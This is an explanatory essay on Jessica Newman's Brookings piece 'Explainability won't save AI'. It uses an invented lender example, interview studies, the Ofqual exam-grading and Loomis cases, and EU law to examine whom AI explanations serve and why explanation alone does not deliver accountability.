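# Jessica Newman's essay "Explainability won't save AI" and the limits of explaining AI decisions

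## What the essay argues and what "explainability" means

Explainability, or explainable AI (XAI), refers to techniques that aim to help people understand why an AI system behaves as it does. The demand for it comes mostly from deep learning, in which a system learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a system can perform well even though nobody, including its builders, can say how it got from a given input to a given output. This becomes a policy problem as well as an engineering one when banks, hospitals and courts use these systems, and governments have tended to respond by asking for explanations. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports that Jobin and colleagues surveyed 84 prominent AI strategy documents in 2019 and found transparency or explainability in 73 of them. Explainable AI has been a major research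 focus at DARPA, the US military's research agency, since 2016.

In 2021 Jessica Newman, then a research fellow at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published an essay warning against expecting too much of this. *Explainability won't save AI* appeared with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Newman holds that explanation techniques have so far mostly helped the engineers who build AI systems, and that explaining a system brings lasting trust only if people also test it, audit it independently and can hold someone liable for the harm it does. The recommendations are chiefly for organisations that develop standards and practices for explainability, and Newman names one of them, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. (Brookings discloses under the essay that IBM gives it money. IBM's own designers are the subjects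 of one of the interview studies on which Newman draws.)

Newman later became director of the Berkeley center's AI Security Initiative, a research programme on managing AI risk, and held that post by March 2024, according to CITRIS Policy Lab's *Tech Policy Summit Speaker Headshots Bios* (2024). Two undated profiles titled *Jessica Newman*, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Tech Policy Press, still give Newman that title but appear to be out of date. UC Berkeley's advertisement *Program Director, AI Security Initiative* set March 17, 2026 as the first date for reviewing applications, and Nada Madkour's own profile now lists Madkour as director. Newman and Madkour both helped write the center's February 2026 risk-management guidance for AI agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

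The essay seems to have attracted little notice. We Count, a project on AI and inclusion at the Inclusive Design Research Centre, summarizes it in two sentences in a resource library, and Newman's CNAS biography does not list it among her publications. The view that explanation techniques are mainly for developers is better known than the essay. Carnegie Mellon University course slides from 2025, for instance, describe explainability as mostly a matter of debugging.

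### Black boxes and the kinds of explanation

A deep learning model is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers choose the shape of the formula and the examples it learns from. An automatic procedure, rather than a person, then adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the examples. Researchers call the result a black box because people know what goes in and what comes out but do not understand how the model gets from one to the other. This problem is separate from secrecy. A developer can print out every parameter and still be unable to tell from them why the model produced a given output, and publishing the code would not help most of a company's customers understand it.

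Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) distinguish local from global explanations in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, one of the studies behind Newman's essay. They write the black box as a function *f* that turns an input *x*, a list of numbers describing a case, into an output *f*(*x*). A local explanation accounts for why *f* gave a particular output for a particular *x*. A global explanation accounts for the model as a whole, for example by building a simpler model that imitates it or by identifying the concepts it has learned.

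Two forms of local explanation matter most here. Feature importance scores how much each entry in *x* contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to *x*, ideally the smallest, that would have changed the output. Another form picks out the training example that most influenced the answer. Developers can avoid the need for these techniques by using an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for people to read directly.

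Transparency is a broader term than explainability. Bhatt and colleagues use it for efforts to give people relevant information about how a model works, which can include its training data and code as well as explanations of its outputs. For example, a lender would be more transparent if it published its error rates, even if it didn't explain any of its decisions.

### A worked example

The following lender is invented. It scores each applicant with the formula

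score = 300 + 4 × income (in thousands of dollars) − 60 × late payments

and approves anyone who reaches 450. An applicant with an income of 50 and one late payment scores 300 + 200 − 60 = 440, and the lender refuses the loan.

To calculate feature importance, the lender needs something to compare the applicant with. Suppose it uses the average applicant, who has an income of 60 and half a late payment and so scores 510. The refused applicant is 70 points below that, and the calculation divides the 70 points between the two inputs:

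| Input | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Points per unit | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income (thousands) | 50 | 60 | +4 | −40 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0.5 | −60 | −30 |
| Score | 440 | 510 | | −70 |

The contributions add up to the gap between the two scores. Practitioners call this property completeness, and Bhatt and colleagues found a lender using it to judge the explanations it gave its loan officers. The most common way of calculating feature importance in their study was the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It switches the inputs one at a time from the average applicant's values to the refused applicant's, records how much the score changes at each switch, and averages the results over every possible order. The order makes no difference in this formula because the effects of income and late payments simply add up. Averaging matters in a deep learning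 model, where the effect of one input usually depends on the others.

The numbers also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. If the comparison is with someone who earns 50 and has never paid late, and who therefore scores 500, income contributes zero and the contribution of the late payment doubles to −60. Both sets of figures are correct, but an applicant would conclude from the first that income was the larger problem and from the second that it had nothing to do with the result.

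A counterfactual explanation does not require comparison with an average applicant. The refused applicant is 10 points short and would have been approved with 2,500 dollars more income, or with no late payment, which would have given a score of 500. The formula does not determine which change is smaller, because that depends on how one weighs 2,500 dollars against a late payment. The income change is more useful as advice, since a person may be able to earn more next year but cannot go back and pay last year's bill on time. Bhatt and colleagues report that counterfactuals that are feasible in the real world are hard to find, and that many techniques only approximate them crudely.

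This lender's model is inherently interpretable. Its formula is a complete global explanation for anyone who can read it, since it shows that each extra thousand dollars adds 4 points and each late payment takes away 60. If the lender replaced it with a deep learning model, it could still send applicants the same kind of letter, listing contributions and suggested changes, but nobody could check the letter by reading the model.

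Even in this example, where every figure is exact, the letter doesn't show whether the record is accurate, whether 60 points is a fair penalty, or who is responsible for correcting a mistake. The late payment may belong to somebody else with a similar name, and the feature importance would still be −30 and the counterfactual would still be true of the formula. An applicant who had never paid late would at least learn from the letter that something was wrong, which is a real benefit.

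### The argument in four premises

Newman does not number the steps of the argument, but it comes apart into four:

1. Different groups want different things from explanations.
2. In practice, explanations serve mainly engineers.
3. Understanding a fault does not correct it.
4. So lasting trust also needs testing, independent audits and liability.

For premise 1, Newman compares three "domains" by taking one document to represent each.

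| Domain | Document | What explanations are for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | A 2018 survey published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers | Justifying results, controlling the system, improving it, discovering new knowledge |
| Deployment | An overview of DARPA's research programme | Giving the system's rationale, showing its strengths and weaknesses, indicating how it will behave in future, helping people work with it |
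| Governance | A policy briefing from the Royal Society | Giving users confidence, guarding against bias, complying with rules, giving people some say in decisions about them |

All three groups want assurance that a system does its job, but only the engineering document stresses control, and only the governance document considers how a system affects the wider community. Newman also notices that engineers expect to keep changing a system, whereas the other two groups seem to want it to stay steady enough for people to form expectations about it. One document per group is weak evidence of what a whole profession wants, but the invented lender shows that the premise is plausible anyway. Its engineers want to know where the model goes wrong, its loan officers want to know when to overrule the score, and the applicant wants to know what to change or dispute. A regulator wants to know whether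 the lender treats one group of people worse than another, and might not be able to tell even from a thousand refusal letters.

The word "user" can refer to different people. In Newman's credit-scoring example, the user is the person who lost points. Bhatt and colleagues use "end user" for anyone who receives the model's output or makes a decision with it, which at a bank would often be the loan officer. A refused applicant is better described as an affected person, meaning someone the system helps to make a decision about, who may never use it.

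Premise 2 is a claim about what organisations do, and it depends on the interview studies that Newman cites. For premise 3, Newman argues that people who come to understand how a biased model reached its result have little reason to trust it more, and may trust it less. Newman's examples are the algorithm that assigned exam grades to students in England and *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, an American case about a criminal risk score. Newman adds that users should not have to judge for themselves whether a system is good enough, or force a change when it is not.

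The conclusion in the title depends mostly on premise 3, that explaining a fault does not repair it. If the only trouble were that explanations suit engineers and neglect everyone else, the obvious remedy would be better explanations for everyone else. But even an explanation that suits its reader leaves the fault in place, so someone must still repair it. In premise 4, Newman turns to audits and liability to get this done. It does not follow from premise 3 that these measures will work, and she gives them only a couple of sentences, with no example of either one working.

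Four of Newman's five recommendations are proposals for improving explainability by widening the range of objectives it serves, establishing ways to measure how good explanations are, reducing the risks explanations create (they can mislead, leak private data or help a competitor copy a model), and giving priority to users' needs. The fifth is to recognise that explainability is not enough.

### The title and the text

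The essay is milder than its title. Newman writes that explainability "may be necessary to achieve trust in AI models" but is "unlikely to be sufficient". "Won't save AI" therefore means only that explainability is not enough on its own. Newman does not claim that explanation is useless, and the essay's recommendations contradict that reading.

The essay is less clear about whether explainability is necessary. Near the end, Newman drops the "may" and writes that trust is "unwarranted without sufficient understanding of how a system works". Yet the recommendation about risks suggests that for some high-stakes decisions it may be better to avoid deep learning, which would remove the need for explainability techniques. These passages are compatible if understanding is necessary and the techniques are one way to get it. People can understand the invented lender's formula, for example, without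 any such technique. Researchers disagree about whether people need even that much understanding before they rely on a system.

"Trust" also has two meanings in the essay. It can mean people's willingness to rely on a system or whether the system deserves that reliance, which is more clearly called trustworthiness. Newman's phrase "achieve trust" suggests willingness, while "unwarranted" is about what a system deserves. Either can change without the other. The lender could win over many applicants by sending each of them a courteous and accurate letter while leaving an unfair formula unchanged. If it instead tested and corrected the formula but sent no letters, the scores would deserve more confidence than applicants had reason to give them.

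## Whose purposes explanations serve in practice

Newman's first two premises are factual. The first is that people in different lines of work want different things from explanations, which the essay supports with three documents. The second is that engineers are mostly the ones who get what they want, which it supports mainly with two interview studies from 2020.

Only the engineering document stresses control, and only the Royal Society briefing makes human agency a goal. The three documents also differ on whose feedback should change a system. According to the Brookings essay, that feedback comes from the engineers themselves in the engineering document, from users in DARPA's programme, and from the wider community in the governance document. At the invented lender, engineers would change the formula if too many borrowers defaulted, and loan officers might get it changed by complaining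 about scores they keep having to overrule. Someone thinking about governance would also want to know what happens to a town where the formula refuses nearly everyone.

Nobody wrote these documents to represent a whole profession. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019) summarises discussions that were current at the time, and the Society now keeps it in an archive with a warning that it may not give the Society's present position. Choosing different documents would have changed Newman's table. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, covers a system's effects on individuals and on wider society, which supports Newman's view. But its first part, *The basics of explaining AI* (2020), gives its purpose as helping organisations explain decisions to the people affected. The closest goal in Newman's governance column is the last, giving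 people some say.

The engineering column has a bigger problem. Besides their main study, Bhatt and colleagues report about twenty interviews with data scientists who were not yet using explainability tools. These people wanted help with debugging and with noticing when incoming data had drifted away from the training data, much as Newman would predict. They also wanted reasons to give customers, and evidence for the internal audits that financial regulation requires, and Newman files both of those under governance. (Fiddler Labs, a company that sells such tools, led the interviews, and one of the questions was whether explainability would help.)

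A person's goals for an explanation seem to depend more on what they are doing with the system than on their profession. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort people into developers, operators who use the outputs to make decisions, validators such as auditors, and subjects, the people affected. They warn that job titles mislead, since a developer becomes a validator during an audit. Premise 1 still holds when people are grouped by role, and is arguably stronger, because Newman's three domains have no separate place for the refused applicant.

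### Who received explanations in 2020

For the main part of their study, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about thirty people at about twenty organisations. Roughly half were research scientists or engineers and a third were executives. The rest were professors who had consulted for companies. The interviewers asked what kinds of explanation each organisation used, who received them and in what setting. The paper tabulates eight deployments:

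| Field | What the model did | Who received the explanation | How the organisation judged it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | Predicted loan repayment | Loan officers | Completeness |
| Insurance | Assessed risk | Risk analysts | Completeness |
| Content moderation | Flagged malicious reviews | Content moderators | Completeness |
| Finance | Distributed cash | Engineers | Sensitivity |
| Facial recognition | Detected smiles | Engineers | Faithfulness |
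| Content moderation | Judged the sentiment of posts | Engineers | Distance |
| Healthcare | Dealt with access to Medicare | Engineers | Distance |
| Content moderation | Detected objects in images | Engineers | Distance |

Five of the eight projects served engineers, three served staff who judge other people's loans, insurance or reviews, and none served an affected person. The Medicare project came closest, because the organisation behind it hoped to tell applicants about errors in their forms and how to correct them. But the table lists only engineers as the people it served, and they could use the same method to compare how robust different models were. Another organisation thought its clients' customer support teams could tell people how much each factor had contributed to a loan decision, for example that their age accounted for 55 percent of it, but the people themselves were still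 not seeing these figures.

The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. One was that explanations often expose spurious correlations, patterns in the data with no causal basis. A company that monitors drivers' faces found that its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. Engineers can use that information, but it would confuse customers. An insurer wanted to show each driver which past drivers had most influenced the price, but the calculation took too long and mostly picked out outliers. Three organisations raised privacy concerns, since outsiders can sometimes use explanations to infer facts about the model or its training data.

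Organisations also lacked a clear idea of why they wanted explanations, and at some of them explainability had become a box to tick. Newman introduces this obstacle with "most importantly", a ranking that is Newman's own. The recommendation to diversify objectives depends on that ranking, because clearer objectives would not have made the insurer's calculation any faster.

Most of the organisations in the study belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI and employed several of the authors. Its members are probably keener than most companies to explain themselves to the public, which makes the absence of affected people from the table more significant. But engineers and executives know their own uses of explanations best, and in an interview they might never mention a lender's standard refusal letter, which gives reasons but may come from a different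 department. The eight cases are also a selection, so "five in eight" is not an estimate of how explanations are used across industry.

Two claims need narrowing. Newman reports that local explanations were the most common kind, but Bhatt and colleagues had chosen to concentrate on local techniques, which they already considered more popular. Their finding that none of their interviewees had deployed a global technique is better evidence for the same point. They also conclude that feature importance is not shown to end users. This is hard to reconcile with their own broad definition of an end user, which includes the loan officers in the first row. The evidence supports the narrower claim that explanations were not reaching affected people.

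Later that year, Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) held a workshop with 33 engineers, designers, lawyers and policymakers, and also concluded, in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, that explainability was not serving transparency for outsiders. This is hardly independent confirmation, since the report cites the interview study for that claim and shares its lead author. A workshop participant from a financial institution did offer a reason, saying that data scientists look after their careers and will attend to explainability only when they have to.

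### What IBM's designers heard from users

The other study, *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), examined users' needs indirectly, through interviews with 20 people at IBM who worked on the design of AI products. The researchers first listed the questions that existing explanation techniques could answer, such as "why this prediction?" and "what would have to change to get a different one?". They added questions about a system's data, outputs and performance, which made nine categories in all. In the interviews, designers listed the questions they had heard from users or expected from them, and then went through the researchers' set on cards. The researchers used the set to find gaps between what the techniques offered and what users needed.

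The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fell into the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product. The rest included how a system changes over time, what its terms mean and what other people's experience of it has been. A question counted as covered if it belonged to a category, whether or not any technique answered it well, and a company can answer many questions about data and performance with ordinary documentation. Coverage of almost three quarters can therefore be consistent with Newman's summary that techniques "largely failed to live up to user expectations".

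Designers said that users mostly want an explanation when something surprises them, and that they want to know why the expected thing didn't happen. Feature importance doesn't show this. One designer described a tool that could attribute a forecast of poor sales to a garment's boot cut, but could not show whether a skinny cut would have sold. Users also wanted explanations they could act on. A supply chain manager who learns that a delivery will be late needs to know whether the cause is the weather or something a phone call would fix. Some users wanted less explanation than designers expected. One designer said that doctors already know how to choose a treatment and would rather have help with everything around that decision.

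Newman does not mention that 37.5 percent of the products discussed in the study explained individual decisions to their users, which is evidence against premise 2. Explanations at IBM were therefore reaching people outside the engineering department, even if they often disappointed them. A refused loan applicant would probably start with a counterfactual question, but such questions came up only three times, perhaps because the people receiving explanations were largely professionals such as doctors and analysts.

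Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they learned about users from designers who all worked at one company. They also acknowledge that their sample favoured products for high-stakes work, where the need for explanation may be greater than usual.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Both studies predate the chatbots and agents that most people now mean by AI. A recent study of news organisations suggests that explanations have still not reached the public there, but it fits premise 2 less neatly than one might expect. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine organisations, among them the BBC, the *Los Angeles Times* and *Der Spiegel*, about the systems that recommend articles to readers. No organisation said that it used explainability algorithms for any purpose. Engineers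 who wanted to know why a recommendation had gone wrong would typically pick a few readers and check by hand. (One interviewee from a product team guessed that the engineers "probably use everything", so there may be more going on than the interviews brought out.)

Three of the nine had built internal dashboards, which editors used to spot unsuitable pairings of articles or to see why a story had failed to attract young readers. Two organisations had decided against giving readers explanations, one because it saw little demand or commercial advantage and the other because it did not personalise its recommendations and so saw little to explain. Others were interested but had more urgent work. At one organisation, only one person, a student, had got in touch about the recommender in its first year. Kareem and colleagues say that their results echo those of Bhatt and colleagues, which is true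 for the public, but engineers in their study were not getting much out of explainability techniques either. News is also a low-stakes case, since a reader loses very little from a poor recommendation, and lenders or hospitals may well behave differently.

Techniques for large language models appear to continue the older pattern. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what the internal parts of a model are doing, for instance by tracing the pathways that lead to an output. Dhar and colleagues describe this work as still largely directed at developers, and they consider its two main methods suitable only for developers. They consider counterfactual explanations suitable for affected people. These matches are their own judgement, and they did not study who uses each method.

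### Standards and measurements

Newman wanted standards bodies to recognise more objectives, find ways to measure explanations and put users first. NIST had started on the first before her essay appeared. In its draft for public comment, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) wrote that different users need different types of explanation. NIST's *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists more than fifty submissions. Many came from companies and trade bodies, including Google, Microsoft, Bank of America and the credit bureau TransUnion, and very few came from civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

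The final version, by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), also titled *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, came out in September 2021, a few months after the essay. Under its principles, an explainable system

- gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes;
- makes its explanations understandable to the people they are meant for;
- gives explanations that correctly reflect how it produced the output;
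- operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

From Newman's perspective, the weak point is the second principle, which lets a company choose the audience for its explanations. A company can therefore satisfy it completely with explanations meant only for its own engineers.

ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, names more audiences. It has separate clauses on developers, users, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects", its term for people affected by a system. Judging by the contents list, the clause on AI subjects takes up part of a page and the catalogue of methods about 25 pages. A draft from March 2025 defines explainability in terms of what "a given human audience" can comprehend, which leaves the same gap as NIST's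 second principle. The document costs 204 Swiss francs, so few refused applicants are likely to read it. Newman's first recommendation has thus largely been followed on paper, but her third has not, because describing what affected people need does not oblige a company to meet those needs.

Measurement has advanced further, at least in research. Phillips and colleagues distinguish between measuring whether people understand an explanation and measuring whether it is true of the model. To test understanding, researchers could show people the invented lender's formula and ask what happens to an applicant with an income of 55 and one late payment. The score is 300 + 220 − 60 = 460, so the lender approves the loan. A harder question is whether the original applicant, refused with a score of 440, would have been approved with 2,000 dollars more income. The answer is no, because the score would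 reach only 448. Researchers can also give people a real task, with and without explanations, and compare how well they do it.

Testing an explanation's accuracy doesn't require human participants. The earlier calculation gave the late payment a contribution of −30 relative to the average applicant. If that is right, replacing the applicant's one late payment with the average of 0.5 should raise the score by 30, and it does, from 440 to 470. In a deep learning model the two figures need not match exactly, because the effect of one input can depend on the others, but a score that barely moved would cast doubt on the explanation. Similarly, for images, researchers delete the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the model's answer changes.

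An explanation can pass one kind of test and fail the other. A full list of a deep learning model's parameters would be perfectly accurate but useless to an applicant. In the last column of the table of deployments, sensitivity and faithfulness concern how an explanation behaves when the inputs change, and distance is how far an input must move to alter the result. An organisation can calculate all of these, as well as completeness, without showing the explanation to anybody. Some organisations had experts review explanations before users saw them, but participants in the 2020 workshop knew of few rigorous tests on people. None of the tests that Phillips and colleagues survey measures whether an explanation helps someone correct a mistaken record or get a decision changed. That is the obvious thing to measure for an affected person, so Newman's second recommendation has not yet been fully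 met.

### Debugging and the public

One may fairly object that premise 2 describes nothing wrong. If engineers use explanations to find and fix faults, everyone who depends on the system benefits. ISO/IEC's specification lists safety and reliability among developers' reasons for wanting explanations, because explanations make bugs easier to find. For example, the company that monitors drivers was also building a drowsiness detector, and a driver is much better off with a detector that works than with a heatmap of his own face. Patients likewise rely on X-ray machines without asking to see the test results.

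This seems right as far as it goes, so counting who receives explanations isn't enough to show who benefits from them. Newman's complaint also depends on engineers missing, or choosing not to fix, some of the faults that hurt people. There are reasons to believe they will. A lender's engineers will look for a spurious correlation that causes bad loans, since it costs the company money. They have less reason to look for a pattern that predicts repayment well but unfairly excludes a group of people. Finding a fault also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. One workshop participant described a language model that confused Paris Hilton with Hilton Hotels and the city of Paris, at an organisation with no procedure for correcting such errors.

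Engineers also can't find some faults by debugging. When an applicant's record includes somebody else's late payment, the formula is still working as its designers intended, so the applicant has to notice the error.

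## Why an explanation alone does not make anyone accountable

A refusal letter may show a loan applicant that the lender counted somebody else's late payment against them, but the applicant still has to get the lender to remove it. Newman's third premise is about this gap between knowing of a fault and fixing it, and in her fourth she proposes testing, independent audits and liability as ways to close it.

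Accountability here means that someone must answer for a system to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* divides this into three parts, following Metcalf and colleagues: someone provides information about how a system works and how it may affect people, a forum evaluates that information, and changes or penalties follow. An explanation supplies only some of the information, not the evaluation or the consequences.

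An explanation can fail to make anyone accountable even when the right body receives it. Under a 2021 Colorado law, insurers must explain to the state regulator how they use outside consumer data in their models. The regulator has a small staff to oversee hundreds of insurers, and according to the paper, it probably couldn't tell from such explanations whether a model discriminates unfairly. Campaigners can't check the explanations instead, because the law keeps the insurers' filings from the public.

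When only developers use explanations, the same company provides the information, evaluates it and decides what to do. Suppose the invented lender's data team finds that the 60-point penalty for a late payment is harsher than repayment records justify. The managers who set the penalty leave it unchanged because defaults are low. The finding was shared openly within the company, but nobody outside knows that the penalty was questioned. Metcalf and colleagues point out that such an arrangement has conflicts of interest, little input from affected people and no outside body to force a change. It also slows the growth of shared norms, since each company settles these matters privately.

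A company can separate the roles internally up to a point. US bank regulators' guidance on models recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent teams with enough influence to get a model changed. This may work reasonably well when a model misjudges the bank's own risks, because neither banks nor regulators want such errors. There is less reason to expect it to work when the fault harms applicants instead.

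### England's exam grades

The government cancelled England's school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers instead submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, adjusted the grades with an algorithm. Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, describes the results in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. The algorithm gave most weight to each school's grades from previous years.

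In a chemistry class of 20 at a school where one pupil in 20 usually gets an A, the pupil the teacher ranked first would get the A. The pupil ranked second would get a B, even if the teacher predicted an A and was right. (This example ignores Ofqual's allowance for how well each year's pupils had done in earlier exams.) Very small classes were exempt from the adjustment because they had too few past results, and this favoured private schools. According to Ofqual's interim report, 39.1 percent of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades.

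In the Brookings essay, Newman uses the students' anger as evidence for premise 3, and the case does show that understanding a biased model doesn't necessarily build trust. A newspaper could explain the algorithm in a paragraph, and the explanation made people trust it less. But the students' outrage is evidence of lost trust, not of missing accountability. Few algorithms that harm people have been remedied so quickly. The government abandoned the grades on August 17, four days after releasing them, and gave students their teachers' grades instead.

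Publishing the method probably helped critics. Ofqual released its report of more than 300 pages on the same day as the results, so they could use it immediately. A grade alone did not show pupils how heavily their school's history had counted, or that small classes were exempt. With those facts, critics could argue that the unfairness came from the rules rather than from individual mistakes. It is hard to say how much this explanation helped, since Scotland had already dropped similar adjustments on August 11, before English pupils received their grades.

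The students also had advantages that most people affected by AI decisions lack. They received their results on the same morning and could protest together, ministers had to answer to Parliament, and a substitute set of grades already existed. People refused a loan each get a separate letter and may never meet one another.

### Judging a system without an agreed goal

Coyle uses the same case to argue that policies often come out of compromises between people with different aims, and that a compromise may hold because nobody spells out the aim. For example, a government can set the criteria for emergency business loans without deciding whether saving jobs matters more than getting its money back. Anyone who automates those decisions has to choose, because an algorithm needs a precise objective. Explaining the algorithm can show which objective was chosen, but not whether it was the right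 one.

In England, the objective of preventing grade inflation at each school conflicted with fairness to individual pupils. The government seems to have stated this objective publicly, although Coyle writes that it had not, and that statisticians might have warned of the consequences if it had. The education secretary's published direction to Ofqual, dated March 31, 2020, asked for grades to follow a similar distribution to previous years. Ministers disclosed the aim more than four months before the results and still went ahead, which is, if anything, better evidence for Newman's third premise than the protests are.

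Coyle's argument also challenges premise 4. An auditor who examines the grading algorithm needs to know whether success means stable grades or fair ones. The auditor can measure both and report how far they conflict, but somebody with political authority has to choose between them. This problem is smaller when everyone wants the same thing, as when a doctor and a patient both want an accurate diagnosis. Coyle adds that governments do surprisingly little systematic monitoring of what their policies achieve, whether or not they use algorithms.

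### What the court allowed in Loomis

Newman's second case is about a defendant who never received an explanation of his risk scores. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. The report prepared for his sentencing included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company that sold COMPAS treated the weighting of the factors behind the scores as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he therefore could not challenge the scores' accuracy, and that using them violated his right to due process.

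Newman's reference to a precedent set by "the 2017 Loomis v. Wisconsin case" conflates two events. In July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State v. Loomis*, setting a precedent that binds only Wisconsin's courts. In June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, which set no precedent and was not a ruling on who was right.

That ruling allows judges to consider COMPAS scores, with conditions. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence. Any sentencing report that includes the scores must also warn the judge that

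- the company keeps its method secret;
- the scores come from data about groups and cannot identify which individuals are dangerous;
- nobody had completed a study validating the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies had raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders disproportionately as high risk;
- its makers designed it to help prison and probation authorities, not to help judges choose sentences.

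Newman mentions racial bias, which the court also included in the warning, but Loomis himself complained of gender discrimination. On accuracy, the court observed that he could check the answers and the criminal record used to calculate his scores. A borrower in the same position could check the number of late payments but would not know that each one took off 60 points.

The Loomis case is weak evidence that explanation is not enough, because Loomis did not get an explanation. The court had the power to change his sentence, but both he and the court lacked information about how the program had scored him. Judges must be warned to be careful with such scores, but the warning does not show how far to discount a particular score.

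Idaho took the opposite approach in 2019. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* describes a state law on tools that assess defendants before trial. Developers must open all their documents and data to public inspection and testing, and cannot claim trade secret protection. The original bill would also have banned any tool that was not "free from bias". Witnesses objected that definitions of fairness conflict, and one asked who would carry out the assessments and who would pay for them. The final law left out the ban. It made the information public but left defence lawyers, researchers and campaigners to act on it.

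### Explaining a decision so that someone can contest it

The best reply to premise 3 is that people need reasons to challenge a decision. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) list this as one of four purposes that reasons serve in law. The other three are improving decisions, respecting the people on both sides as responsible agents, and strengthening the authority of whoever decides. They argue that machine explanations serve all but the last of these purposes badly. For example, having to write down and defend reasons encourages a judge to think more carefully, but it has no such effect on software. An explanation can still make people more willing to accept a decision, which is dangerous if the decision is bad.

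This leaves out how a duty to explain affects the people who build the software. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, a lender that refuses credit must give specific and accurate reasons. *Five policy uses* quotes a creditor's officer who said that this requirement forces developers to ask whether they are "comfortable telling the world" that they rely on each variable. The rules may also lead lenders to prefer models that people can read directly. In 2022 the US consumer finance regulator warned that a complicated model was no excuse for failing to give reasons, and that explanations derived from an approximation of the model might not be accurate enough. So a duty to explain can improve a system before anyone contests a decision, which premise 3 omits. But one officer's remark does not show that the duty reduces discrimination, and other analysts find that the notices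 rarely help the people who receive them.

The European Union has gone further in linking the explanation of a decision to the ability to challenge it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated assessment of the customer's creditworthiness by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer's credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by failing to provide meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU Court of Justice what the agency had to do.

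The EU Court of Justice answered in February 2025, and its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims trade secrets, it must show the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. This procedure, which was absent in Loomis, allows a body with legal powers to examine the method even when the affected person cannot.

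The history of the case is less encouraging. The customer had already won a final ruling and still could not get the information. The Vienna court referred its questions in February 2022, as the text of the EU Court of Justice judgment shows, and waited three years for a reply. That reply interprets the law and leaves the dispute itself to the Austrian courts. It also concerns what the agency must tell the customer, not whether the operator must offer the contract. The GDPR separately allows people to contest certain fully automated decisions and to ask for a human to intervene, and without that right a perfect explanation would only tell them why they had lost. (The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.)

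An explanation helps most when the mistake is about one person, like the late payment that was someone else's. If the applicant did pay late but the 60-point penalty is unfair, the letter accurately describes an unfair rule, and the applicant has no factual error to correct. Challenging the rule takes evidence about many applicants and a regulator or court willing to look at it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems. The decision must have a legal or similarly serious effect that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on fully automated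 decisions, the article can apply when a human makes the final choice. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it does not oblige the organisation to reconsider the decision.

Article 86 appears to be in force already, since the AI Act has applied generally from August 2, 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But Article 86 depends on the rules for classifying high-risk systems of this kind, which a July 2026 amendment postponed until December 2, 2027, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. It is doubtful that anyone can make much use of Article 86 before then. The postponed rules also include the duty to tell people that an organisation is using such a system on them, and someone who doesn't know about the system is unlikely to ask for an explanation of it.

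### Liability when nobody can explain the harm

Liability law lets a judge order a company to pay, and an explanation alone does not. But in the EU, a person claiming compensation normally has to show that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. *Five policy uses* points out that both are harder to show when a complex model made the decision, and that the expert analysis may cost more than most people can afford. Explanation techniques usually wouldn't settle the matter, because they rarely establish what caused a particular harm. A developer who never used them could argue in court that they are too unreliable to be part of normal practice.

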